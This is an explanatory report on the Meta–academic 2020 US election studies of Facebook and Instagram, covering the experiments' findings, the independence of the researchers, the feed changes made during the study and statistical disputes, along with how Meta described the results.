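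Leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump by an estimated 0.026 on a scale where a Trump vote counts as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. An effect of that size would arise if 2.6% of Trump's voters stayed at home, and it could matter in a close election. But after a correction for testing many outcomes, it narrowly missed the significance threshold that the team had set in advance. Opinions of Trump also moved less than one would expect if the effect were real. Without pre-registration, some writers would have been tempted to make this result the headline and others to leave it out.

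*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports results on well-being from the same experiment. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small, but they are among the few findings in the project that reflect badly on the products themselves.

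### Removing political ads

For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. For a second group on Facebook, it removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. Including the control groups, 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users took part.

The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Presidential ads went mostly to a party's own supporters, and 46% of them asked for money while 26% tried to persuade. Few of the political ads were the secret messages to wavering voters that many people had feared after Cambridge Analytica. Removing the political ads had no significant effect on any of nine main outcomes, including turnout, polarisation and vote choice. For knowledge, polarisation, participation and trust in the election, Allcott and colleagues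 could rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations.

The ads could still have been a good investment for the campaigns, even if they had little effect on the electorate as a whole. Social media ads are so cheap that an effect too small for the experiment to detect could be worth the money. The estimates are consistent with up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, compared with about six for television ads in earlier research.

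The experiment also ended early. The team had planned to run it into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped serving political ads from 4 November. Meta had its own reasons to do this around a tense election, and nothing suggests that it meant to disrupt the study. Still, controlling the analysis plan did not give the academics control over the platform where the experiment ran.

### What American users saw

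Other papers in the project described what people saw on the platforms without changing it. For these, the team could use aggregated records covering nearly all American adults on Facebook.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, covered 208 million users. The paper compared the political news that people's friends, pages and groups had posted, the news that appeared in their feeds, and the news they engaged with. At each stage it measured segregation on a scale from 0, where conservatives and liberals see the same things, to 1, where they see entirely different things. Segregation was high. A large part of Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience, and no comparable part had a liberal one. Most of the misinformation was in the conservative part, and audiences were mostly conservative for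 97% of the political news stories that fact-checkers had rated false. The 97% figure also appears in AllSides' *Facebook opened its doors to researchers* (2023).

Whether the algorithm added to the segregation depends on whether researchers count websites or individual links. Suppose that YouTube hosts two videos, one that only conservatives watch and one that only liberals watch. Segregation is 0 when counted by website, because both groups visited YouTube, but 1 when counted by link. In the study, segregation rose between the first and second stages when the team counted websites, but not when it counted links. Messing argues that links are the better measure, since counting websites can hide segregation within a site. By that measure, the ranking algorithm made little difference on average, though it could still have shaped the first stage by recommending friends and groups.

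*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the US 2020 Election* (2024) traced about a billion posts that people had reshared at least once. Most content reached large audiences through pages, which can broadcast to all their followers. Misinformation spread more slowly, from person to person in long chains, and a small number of very active users did much of the spreading. The team suspected that Facebook's rules had contributed to this pattern, because they were aimed mostly at pages and groups.

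A 2026 paper studied deceptive networks, which are groups of accounts that hide who runs them in order to make money or gain political influence. These networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active American adults on the platform, according to the abstract in *US 2020 Election Study*, a list kept by CSMaP, Tucker's centre at New York University. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and much of their reach came from ordinary users resharing their posts. People who saw content from two money-making networks differed politically from people who didn't, but CSMaP's *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* reports that most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what these people were like beforehand.

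### Untrustworthy sources

In July 2026 the project returned to misinformation with an experiment published in *Science Advances*, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, led the paper. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), who was not involved, has described its methods and results.

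The team counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. Across 231 million Facebook accounts, such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, and on Instagram the figure was 0.1%. But exposure was very uneven, with about 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

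Meta then spent three months removing posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut their exposure to such posts by about 70%. None of ten outcomes changed measurably on either platform. Users with the filtered feeds were about as polarised as the control group, trusted the media about as much and were no better at recognising falsehoods.

It is unsurprising that a typical user's outcomes did not change, because the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook participant saw each day. The heaviest consumers' outcomes did not change either, but those estimates are less precise. A random sample of 16,000 Facebook users would contain only about 400 people from the most exposed 2.5%, too few to rule out a small or moderate effect. That group comes to almost six million accounts across Facebook.

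The 1.1% is also best read as the share from known repeat offenders. Fact-checkers can review only a small part of what people post, and the study counted a source as trustworthy unless they had caught it at least twice. Meta could not easily repeat the experiment today because it ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

The project had published at least ten papers by the autumn of 2026, six years after the election. Clegg had spoken of 16 in total. Four came out together in July 2023, and at least six more followed from 2024 on. The team also began releasing data in July 2023 through ICPSR, an archive at the University of Michigan. University researchers can apply to use the data in a clean room to check the results or to study elections.

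### What the partnership made possible, and what three months can't show

An outsider could have run a deactivation experiment without Meta, since it only requires money to pay people to log off. Allcott and Gentzkow had done so in 2018 with a much smaller sample. The other experiments needed Meta to alter the feeds and record what each participant saw. The team could also link these records to surveys and, in some of the studies, to official voting and donation records. Because the study began before the election, the team could measure people's opinions both before and after the treatment. The links dataset from Social Science One had none of these features, so researchers could use it to see which groups had viewed a story but not to measure how the story affected them.

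However, the experiments lasted between five weeks and three months, whereas polarisation builds up over decades. In the United States, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If Facebook now caused all of that growth, and leaving Facebook stopped it, five weeks without Facebook would make a difference of about 0.002 standard deviations. The margin of error in the deactivation experiment was about 0.03, or fifteen times as large, so the experiment could not have detected even an effect of that size.

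This crude calculation suggests that the experiment could detect fast effects better than slow ones. If Facebook kept people angry from day to day, they should have calmed down soon after leaving, and the experiment had a good chance of detecting that change. The results are therefore real evidence against large, fast effects, but much weaker evidence about slow ones.

The study's timing also limits how widely its findings apply. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, Americans hear about politics from many sources and most have made up their minds, so changing one source may matter less than it would in a quieter year or in a country where voters are less settled. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group was not using Facebook as it normally runs. Only about 1.3% of the Facebook users invited to the feed and advertising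 experiments consented. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population, but they could do so only for traits they had measured.

The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, while everyone around them kept the normal one. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from the ranking which kinds of posts spread, and gradually change what they write. A politician who learns that angry posts reach more people will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. To measure that effect, Meta would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the politicians and publishers who post there, for long enough that they adapt.

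## Why did the study's own observer call it "independence by permission"?

Michael Wagner used the phrase because Meta let the academics publish what they found, but decided which data they could have and which changes to its platforms they could test. He trusted the results, but he objected that the academics were independent only because the company they were studying allowed it, and he did not want other partnerships to copy the arrangement.

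### Wagner's task and evidence

Wagner, a journalism professor, was the project's rapporteur, or independent observer. Facebook invited him in 2020 and asked him to publish an account of the process "in order to validate" its safeguards. That was an odd request to make of an independent observer, because Facebook was assuming what he would find. But he was not a paid Meta employee or a member of the academic team. He also will not co-author any of the project's papers, under the rules in the supplement to the deceptive networks paper, which Jennifer Pan, Young Mie Kim and Yiqing Xu led.

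In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Justin Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner at length within a week of the first papers being published. Wagner described a more critical task than the one in Facebook's announcement. He wanted to know whether Meta had steered the academics towards questions that made it look good, whether they had kept to the rules they set themselves, and whether the project could be a model for others.

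By then he had sat through about 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person, more than 500 hours in all. He had held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team, and had also talked to research funders and outside experts. He could read emails, drafts, code, journal reviews and the project's governing documents, including the changes the two sides made to those documents.

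Wagner joined in June 2020, three months after the academics began discussing ideas, so he did not see the earliest choices being made. He describes attending joint meetings and some of the academics' own meetings, but none that Meta's staff held among themselves, and he therefore knows much more about what Meta did than about why.

### Why he trusted the work

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". He often saw the two sides disagree about methods. Meta's researchers were eager to make suggestions, but the academics did not always take them. The academics made the final choice of methods and decided how to interpret the results.

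The academics also limited the involvement of Meta's executives and publicists. Managers outside the research team were supposed to see the first four papers only a few weeks before publication. The academics had their own public relations team and would not let Meta's publicists join discussions of how to describe the findings. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement on the results before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and the company waited.

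Meta could review each paper before publication and ask for changes to protect confidential or personal information, or to meet its legal obligations. The supplement to the deceptive networks paper mentions one such request, in which Meta's privacy and legal staff asked the academics to clarify the company's policies on disabling and deleting accounts. The request looks harmless, but it means that the right of review extended to how a paper described Meta.

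In his Platformer column *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, the journalist Casey Newton interprets Wagner as saying that Meta mostly kept its promises. That reading is fair, because Wagner's criticism is mainly about things Meta had never promised.

### Money and raw data

Wagner set out conditions that social media research must meet to be truly independent, and went through them with Hendrix. One is that a study must not rely wholly on the company for funding. Wagner said the Meta study failed this condition because Meta had paid for it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023) gives the sum as $20 million. Foundations and universities paid for the academics' assistants, so one could dispute that judgment, but there would have been no participants to survey without Meta's money.

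The academics took none of the money. Tucker told Kurt Wagner (2020), a Bloomberg reporter who shares the observer's surname, that this was "crucial to our independence". They therefore had no financial stake in the results, but they already had ties to the company. According to the declarations in the supplement, 16 of the 17 original academics had attended a Meta event where the company paid for food, travel or lodging. Facebook had also paid Stroud for consulting in 2018 and 2019, and Tucker for organising a conference in 2017.

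The project also failed Wagner's condition that academics have access to the raw data. Academics normally have the data on their own computers. Here, Meta's employees ran the analyses on raw user data, as *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from the University of North Carolina's research centre CITAP, also points out. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while a Meta researcher tried something out. They received only aggregated data for the platform as a whole, according to their own announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

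Wagner's "no" needs a small qualification because, according to the supplement, academics also ran some analyses themselves inside Meta's clean room, on data without identifying details. But Meta's team had prepared these data from the raw records, using code that the academics had approved. Someone who can read the code but not the raw records may not notice that some records are missing. Outsiders took about nineteen months to notice the missing users in the links dataset.

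Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, paid by the company and able to see what its staff see. Wagner told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that the academics had rejected this option to remain wholly independent, and that they therefore did not get the raw data.

The researchers therefore had to choose between seeing the raw data and staying off Meta's payroll. They expected intense scrutiny and decided that taking Meta's money was the greater danger. That was probably right for their credibility, because critics could easily have dismissed even a good study by people Meta paid. But it meant relying on Meta's employees for work the researchers would normally have done or checked themselves. Meta created this dilemma, since people can analyse records without being paid by the company that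 holds them, although an employment contract does give a company more legal control over people who handle its users' data.

Wagner also doubts that academics elsewhere could turn down Meta's money as the Americans did. The Americans could do so because their universities and other funders paid for research assistants and publicity. Experts in many other countries have no such support, which is one of his reasons for not treating the project as a model.

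### The network data that Meta could have supplied

Independent researchers must also be able to learn from people inside the company how its platform operates. Wagner gave a mixed score on this condition. The academics learned a great deal they could not have learned elsewhere, such as what data Meta records, how long it keeps the data and how much work it takes to make the data usable for social science.

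The outside academics had to know what to ask. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers were committed scholars who would answer a question truthfully and precisely but were very unlikely to volunteer anything. If the precise answer was no, they would say no, even if they knew of something similar that would have served. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Wagner wrote that "researchers don't know what they don't know" and that companies have no clear incentive to tell them everything.

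One episode fits that description. The lead academics on one of the *Science* papers wanted network data, which records who is connected to whom. Posts travel along these connections, so without the data a researcher can count the people who saw a story but will struggle to work out through whom it reached them. Meta refused to provide network data at the level of individuals, and the team wrote the paper without it.

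After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. The academic pointed out that Meta had told them no. The Meta researcher then explained that there were different kinds of network data, and that another group in the project was using some of them for its own paper.

This may have been a misunderstanding. The academics had asked for individual records, Meta had refused, and nobody thought to mention the alternative. Or Meta's researchers may have known that another kind of data might work and kept quiet. Wagner says he can't know which is true. He reports that he didn't see Meta's researchers hold anything back about methods, but he saw possible signs that they did about data, where a company has more to lose. Even if it was a misunderstanding, the academics learned too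 late that other data might have improved their paper, and only because one of them happened to complain.

### Which papers came first

Wagner's conditions also include a say in the order of the work. The project had about 17 papers planned when he spoke to Hendrix, and the team could not write them all at once. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the papers on the platform experiments first. They had told Wagner in interviews that they thought these papers were the least likely to show large effects.

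Wagner said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, a press extract, that Meta's researchers "pushed" to get the experiments done first. A cynic might see this as an attempt to make the first and biggest wave of publicity about how little Facebook mattered. Many of the headlines in July 2023 did suggest that Facebook was not the problem. According to CITAP, Wagner also worried that the first papers would get the most attention even if later ones showed larger effects.

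The innocent explanation for finishing the experimental papers first is that experiments are quicker. An analyst mostly has to compare the average outcomes of two groups, and editors at leading journals like studies that can establish causes. Wagner told Hendrix that the experiments also did not require the team to merge in survey data, but this is doubtful because the feed experiments measured political attitudes through surveys. Still, the academics chose to start with the papers they could finish soonest, as most people would. Wagner calls the order a joint decision that Meta guided.

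The team could instead have started with a comprehensive description of what circulated on Facebook, a much larger job. That paper's lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for a tenure case, whereas more of the early papers' lead authors already held senior positions.

The list of publications in Tech Policy Press gives some support to both readings. One of the four papers from July 2023 was a non-experimental study of ideological segregation, which was unflattering to Facebook. The experiments published later also found little effect on political opinions, so the early ones did not give a false impression of the rest. But the paper on how misinformation spread did not appear until December 2024, and the one on deceptive networks until 2026, when far fewer people were paying attention. Whatever Meta's researchers intended, their advice had an effect that would have suited the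 company.

### What Meta ruled out

Wagner describes a refusal by Meta that had larger consequences than one might expect from its right to turn down studies on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. Some of the academics wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation or help people tell true claims from false ones. Meta would not let them propose anything that required new engineering to change how Facebook worked.

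A company could call almost any such proposal infeasible, since engineers' time is always short. As a result, the experiments removed something from the platform or returned to an older design. A regulator can learn from them that a chronological feed probably won't make people less polarised within three months, but not whether a feed designed to reduce polarisation would.

Meta was fairly comfortable sharing totals, such as how many people had liked posts containing misinformation. It was more reluctant to let academics examine what people wrote, which they wanted to use for purposes such as training software to recognise hateful language. Wagner attributes this reluctance to worries about privacy and public relations. He quotes an outside expert's warning, which CITAP repeats, that "what data is made available shapes what is asked and answered".

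He is more forgiving about the decision to study only the United States. The team was already working on roughly 17 papers, and he thinks a dozen or more papers across several countries would probably have required four times the investment from Meta. Meta and the academics could instead have run two studies in six countries, but that would have been a different project.

The choice of academics is harder to assess. They all had links to Social Science One. Wagner calls choosing them this way efficient, but also open to the charge that Meta had vetted them in advance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe previous engagement with Meta as a condition of joining, and cite the project as an example of "performative collaboration", in which a company shares data mainly to serve its own ends. According to the supplement, the link to Social Science One was one of the criteria for choosing the original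 team, alongside expertise, and Meta had no veto. Some members were also long-standing critics of Meta, so the team is unlikely to have been made up of its allies.

### Meta's claim of full independence

Clegg wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". The word evidently mattered to the company. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger counted 18 uses of "independent" in Meta's press release.

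Wagner's evidence largely supports the claim of intellectual independence, at least once a study was under way. The claim of operational independence is hard to defend, because Meta changed the feeds and handled the raw data.

The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the academics, Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, also a press extract, Wagner objects that Meta held all the data and provided only certain kinds. Both statements can be true if the academics mostly asked for data they knew existed and thought they could get, so a high rate of approved requests is weak evidence of open access.

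Wagner wrote that the collaboration had "resulted in independent research", but also that independence by permission "is not independent at all". Both statements can be true if the first is about how the academics behaved and the second is about their position relative to Meta. They made their own judgements, but they had no right to the data. Meta could have refused them access at the start, and academics whom it does refuse have no one to appeal to.

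### Would full independence have been enough?

Munger agrees with Wagner about the quality of the work and its dependence on Meta. He calls the experiments "simply beautiful" and compares changing a platform's feed to manipulating gravity. But he thinks regulators can't learn what they need to know from even the best study of this kind, and his reasons would still apply if Meta had handed over everything.

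His main argument is that platforms change faster than academics can study them. Scientists usually repeat a study to find out whether its results hold elsewhere. Nobody can repeat this one, because the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist and Meta is unlikely to agree to it again. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, in response to TikTok. The experiment with Instagram's chronological feed had ended by then, but its results did not come out until 2023, so they described a product that users no longer had.

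The papers warn readers against generalising to other countries, periods or ranking systems. Munger finds these warnings almost empty because they amount to admitting that the study does not answer the question people care about. The deactivation paper suggests that its results can inform readers' "priors", but he replies that nobody measured what readers believed beforehand or how much the results should change it. He objects most to the paper's closing hope that it can "constrain the discussion" about social media and democracy, and asks what people were saying before that they can't say now.

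The argument is strong against treating the experiments as a general verdict on social media, but weaker against more limited uses of them. In 2023 some politicians were still calling for chronological feeds, so a large test in which such a feed left polarisation unchanged was relevant to them, even though it was three years old. An old result is usually better than a guess if readers can tell which parts of the platform have changed since the test.

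In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2024), Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms proactively, because even the companies do not understand their platforms' effects. According to notes on the article by Fabio Giglietto, who found the error in the links dataset, Munger wants regulators to make platforms study and disclose these effects. Munger estimates that Meta spent $20–25 million on the election project, about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue, and so could afford to find out far more.

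A duty to disclose would partly solve the problem of outdated results, because Meta, unlike academics, can repeat an experiment every year. But it would also put the company back in charge of the evidence about itself. Wagner's account suggests that this evidence could be skewed without anyone lying, through the choice of what to test and what to publish first. Outsiders would therefore need enough data to check the disclosures.

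### What Wagner would change

Some of Wagner's recommendations concern time. The team had about five months between its first discussions and the start of the study to design the experiments, pre-register them and get ethical approval, which he compares to "building the plane while we are flying it". He thinks the academics did remarkably well, but made decisions in the rush that nobody should want to repeat. Ideally, they would have started almost two years before the election and run the experiments early for some participants and late for others, to see whether people respond differently at the height of a campaign.

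Wagner also wants legal protection for researchers inside the companies, so that they can share more data and speak more openly about how a platform works. This would address the problem in the network data episode, where the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was available. Wagner thinks highly of the in-house researchers and blames the constraints they work under. He expects companies to oppose such protection because it would make bad news more likely to get out.

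Finally, Wagner asks for wider access to raw data for researchers who can work without regard to what a company would like to pursue or suppress. He accepts that privacy is a real obstacle. In the election study, Meta and the academics got around it by leaving the data with Meta, and he wants experts to work seriously on a solution that doesn't require this. He says some of Meta's long-standing critics joined the project partly to learn enough about the company's data to help design better rules for access.

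## How far can results from company partnerships be trusted?

Readers can trust most of the measurements from the 2020 election study, but they support narrower conclusions than Meta and many headline writers drew. Critics mostly accept that the academics were honest, but object that Facebook's feed was unusual during the experiments, that the study set a higher bar for harms than Meta's researchers had set for benefits, and that Meta could describe the results as it liked. In the rest of the field, readers often can't tell which papers have company ties.

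### The control group's feed changed halfway through

In the chronological-feed experiment, the control group kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. Around the start of November 2020, less than six weeks into the three-month experiment, Meta began making 63 temporary changes to that feed, known as break-glass measures, to rank untrustworthy election news lower. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did not report the changes in their 2023 paper.

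In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the changes mattered. They used the links dataset from Social Science One, Facebook's first academic partnership, to check its second. They classified more than a thousand news outlets using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and counted an outlet as untrustworthy if its factual reporting was rated "mixed" or worse. They then tracked weekly views of trustworthy and untrustworthy news over the year around the experiment.

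Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24% lower than during the rest of that year. The result was similar with ratings from NewsGuard, another grading service. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* makes a stronger claim, that the measures cut views of misinformation by "at least 24%". Bagchi and colleagues' figure is approximate and refers to the share of views, not the number.

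Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. The measures could have been active for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. A 24% cut on those days averages about 13.5% over the whole experiment, which means the algorithmic feed's share would have been 68.3 without the measures. If they had been active throughout, it would have been 77.8 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76).

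| Assumption | Algorithmic feed (chronological = 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from the measures | 59.1 | 40.9% |
| 24% cut from 3 November | 68.3 | 31.7% |
| 24% cut throughout | 77.8 | 22.2% |

The assumption in the second row fits the dates best, and under it the measures explain a little over a fifth of the published gap. The criticism therefore makes the finding smaller but does not reverse it, because the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. To close the gap, the measures would have had to cut the share of untrustworthy content by about 73% from 3 November on.

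These numbers are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the calculation assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. The 24% also comes from a comparison over time, with no control group of its own. It understates the effect of the measures if people posted more election misinformation after the vote, and overstates it if people turned to mainstream outlets to follow the count.

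It is harder to tell how the 63 measures affected the paper's main result, that the chronological feed did not change political attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm makes people more polarised, switching them to a chronological feed might reduce polarisation, but an experiment could miss this if its control feed had unusually few posts from untrustworthy sources. The project's later experiment offers some reassurance, because it removed most posts from those sources for three months and found no measurable change in attitudes. The smaller reduction in the control group's feed therefore probably didn't change attitudes much either. However, that experiment ran around the same election, and the public still does not know the exact effects and timing of most of the measures.

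### Who knew about the measures?

The measures were not a complete secret. Platformer mentioned them in its July 2023 column on the first papers. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, told *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, that Facebook had publicly said it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. Thorp asked whether Facebook should have been more forthcoming with them. Wagner replied that its conduct "doesn't do Facebook any favors" when so many people are looking for things it has hidden. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming. According to Courthouse News, the paper had 12 co-authors from Meta, so at least some of its contributors were well placed to find out what was happening to the feed.

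In their reply, the original authors accepted that readers should not apply the results to algorithms from outside the study period, but maintained that their overall conclusions stood. One of them, Neil Malhotra, makes the same point about the period in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. The authors also pointed out that their paper included a caveat about changes to the algorithm. However, the caveat that Bagchi and colleagues quote from it is that another alternative to Facebook's ranking might have given different results. This caveat concerns the treatment group's feed, whereas the break-glass measures altered the control group's.

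In September 2024, *Science* published the criticism and the reply with an editorial by two of its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Such criticism usually just appears below the paper on the journal's website. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, reported that the editors wanted a more prominent caveat. The paper's data were sound but its readers lacked a fact they needed, so this response was reasonable, although it came fourteen months after the headlines.

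Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on industry influence, compare the measures to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison fairly describes the effect on the data, but it also suggests that Meta took the measures for the sake of the study. The dates are evidence against that, since the experiment ended on 23 December and the drop in untrustworthy news lasted until March. Meta also had an obvious reason to act during a tense election and its aftermath. Bagchi and colleagues are more careful, and say only that a company that knows about a study could conceivably change its algorithm to look better.

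Pre-registration can't prevent a platform from changing how it ranks its feed during a study, because it covers only the researchers' plan. A dated log of major ranking changes, open to the research team and the journal's reviewers, would have solved most of the problem. The reviewers could then have asked for separate results from before and after 3 November.

Later changes to the feed were larger still. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked nearly 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78%, while reactions to a comparison group of 21 non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, then gained the most when Facebook relaxed its policy in 2025. Reactions are only a stand-in for views, but a fall of that size means the algorithm in the 2020 experiment is a poor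 guide to the one people use now. A newer experiment would help, but Meta said in 2023 that it had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024 (Hendrix and Barrett, *The Politics of Social Media Research*, 2024).

### One result and two standards of proof

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise the statistics. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump by an estimated 0.026 on the team's scale, with a p-value of 0.015. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result no longer counted as significant. Meta's researchers had used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, and the ordinary 0.05 in studies of its benefits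 for voter turnout. By either standard, the effect on votes would have counted as significant.

The correction exists because false alarms add up. Allcott and colleagues tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, which makes 16 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

A team that reported every such result as a discovery would be wrong more often than it would like. The team therefore controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. The simplest method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, m, and divides it by its rank, k:

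$$q \approx \frac{p \times m}{k}$$

The two results on political participation had the smallest p-values, so the Trump result ranks third. Multiplying its p-value of 0.015 by the 16 tests and dividing by the rank of 3 gives 0.080. The team used a slightly less strict version, which first estimates how many of the effects are absent. It counts the two participation effects as real, which leaves 14 tests, and 0.015 × 14 ÷ 3 gives 0.070. Dividing that by 1 − 0.070 gives 0.075. The published q-value is 0.076, and the difference comes from rounding the p-value.

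The criticism's figures are therefore right, but a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump is only one way to read the result. The same estimate could mean that 1.3% of Trump's voters switched to Biden. In the sample, Trump's share of the two-party vote fell by an estimated 1.16 percentage points.

The correction also affected the result on polarisation, the question most people cared about. Leaving Facebook reduced dislike of the other party by 0.031 standard deviations, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction raised the p-value to 0.189. Without it, the paper would have reported that Facebook both polarised its users and won votes for Trump.

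The team was still right to apply the correction. They registered the rule on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts, and applied it to every outcome, whether or not the result would embarrass the company. Making an exception for the estimate for Trump votes would have made the paper less trustworthy, even though that estimate stays below zero under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out of the study.

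Even if every study is honest, readers who compare studies can be misled when harms have to pass a stricter threshold than benefits. Suppose that Facebook has 100 small benefits and 100 small harms, and that each true effect is twice as large as the standard error of the study that measures it. With a p-value threshold of 0.1, researchers would detect about 64 of the benefits. If the threshold for harms were about 0.010, which is what the Trump result would have needed to pass, they would detect only about 28 of the harms. The literature would then suggest that Facebook has more than twice as many benefits as harms.

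There may be good reasons for part of the difference. A study with one or two main outcomes needs less correction than a study with 16, and standards change over the years. But the number of outcomes is a design choice. In the same experiment, people who left Facebook became better at telling true stories from false ones. The uncorrected p-value for this result is 0.012, which is stronger evidence than for the Trump result, but the q-value is 0.132, partly because the team classed it as one of many secondary outcomes. A company that wanted to hide a harm could suggest measuring more outcomes. Nothing suggests that Meta did so here, and readers can protect themselves most simply by looking at the estimate and its margin of error. For the Trump vote, the range is −0.046 to −0.005, which is much more informative than "not significant".

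Design choices that don't involve statistics can also bias a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Twitter. The company tested whether notes by volunteer fact-checkers reduced the spread of misleading posts, and it reported a meaningful reduction. But it counted only the sharing that happened after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already taken place. Counting all sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion.

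### What Meta said the papers showed

The academics controlled the text of their papers but not how Meta described the findings. In July 2023 Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (hostility towards the other party) or have "meaningful effects" on key political attitudes.

The first of the statement's two claims depends on the word "alone". Just Security's *The Meta Studies* calls it a straw man, since no serious analyst thinks that social media is the only cause of polarisation. Cable television, talk radio and the realignment of the parties all came before social media. Critics argue that social media makes existing hostility worse, and a study can't refute them by showing that Facebook did not cause polarisation by itself.

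People dispute the second claim, that the platforms' features have no meaningful effects on attitudes. The experiments tested a few changes for three months at the end of a presidential campaign, while Clegg wrote about key features of the platforms in general. Stroud, one of the two lead academics, told The Wall Street Journal that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements", and that Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make". Clegg conceded that the questions were not fully settled, and mentioned the finding that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news.

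*Science* objected too, but it overstated the findings in the opposite direction. It titled its package of papers "Wired to Split". According to the Journal's report, which Platformer summarises, Meta and the outside researchers both asked for a question mark, and *Science* refused. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the package, wrote to Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms "are an important part of what is keeping people divided". The study of news exposure found high segregation, but the algorithm's contribution depended on whether the team counted websites or links, and the experiments found no effect of the algorithm on polarisation. The academics were therefore more cautious than both the company and the journal.

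The Journal's opening line, reproduced in AllSides' *Does Facebook Polarize Users?* (2023), shows that the argument began before the results were public. Stroud and Tucker had got Meta to hold back Clegg's statement until the papers were out, but they could not change its content. Wagner told Hendrix in an interview that some of Clegg's claims went beyond both these papers and the wider research.

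Many newspapers ran headlines close to Meta's version. Politico's was "New studies: Facebook doesn't make people more partisan", though none of the papers had shown this. Wagner thought people who follow the subject closely would discount anything Meta said, but a casual reader might see a headline about independent researchers and believe it. So the independence the academics had protected by refusing Meta's money also made the company's interpretation more persuasive.

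Meta did the same in May 2024, when the deactivation study came out. It said the findings were consistent with the earlier papers in showing "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's lead authors, told NBC News that the study could not show whether social media causes polarisation over a decade. In a press release, he added that his team was not ruling out other ways the platforms might contribute over time.

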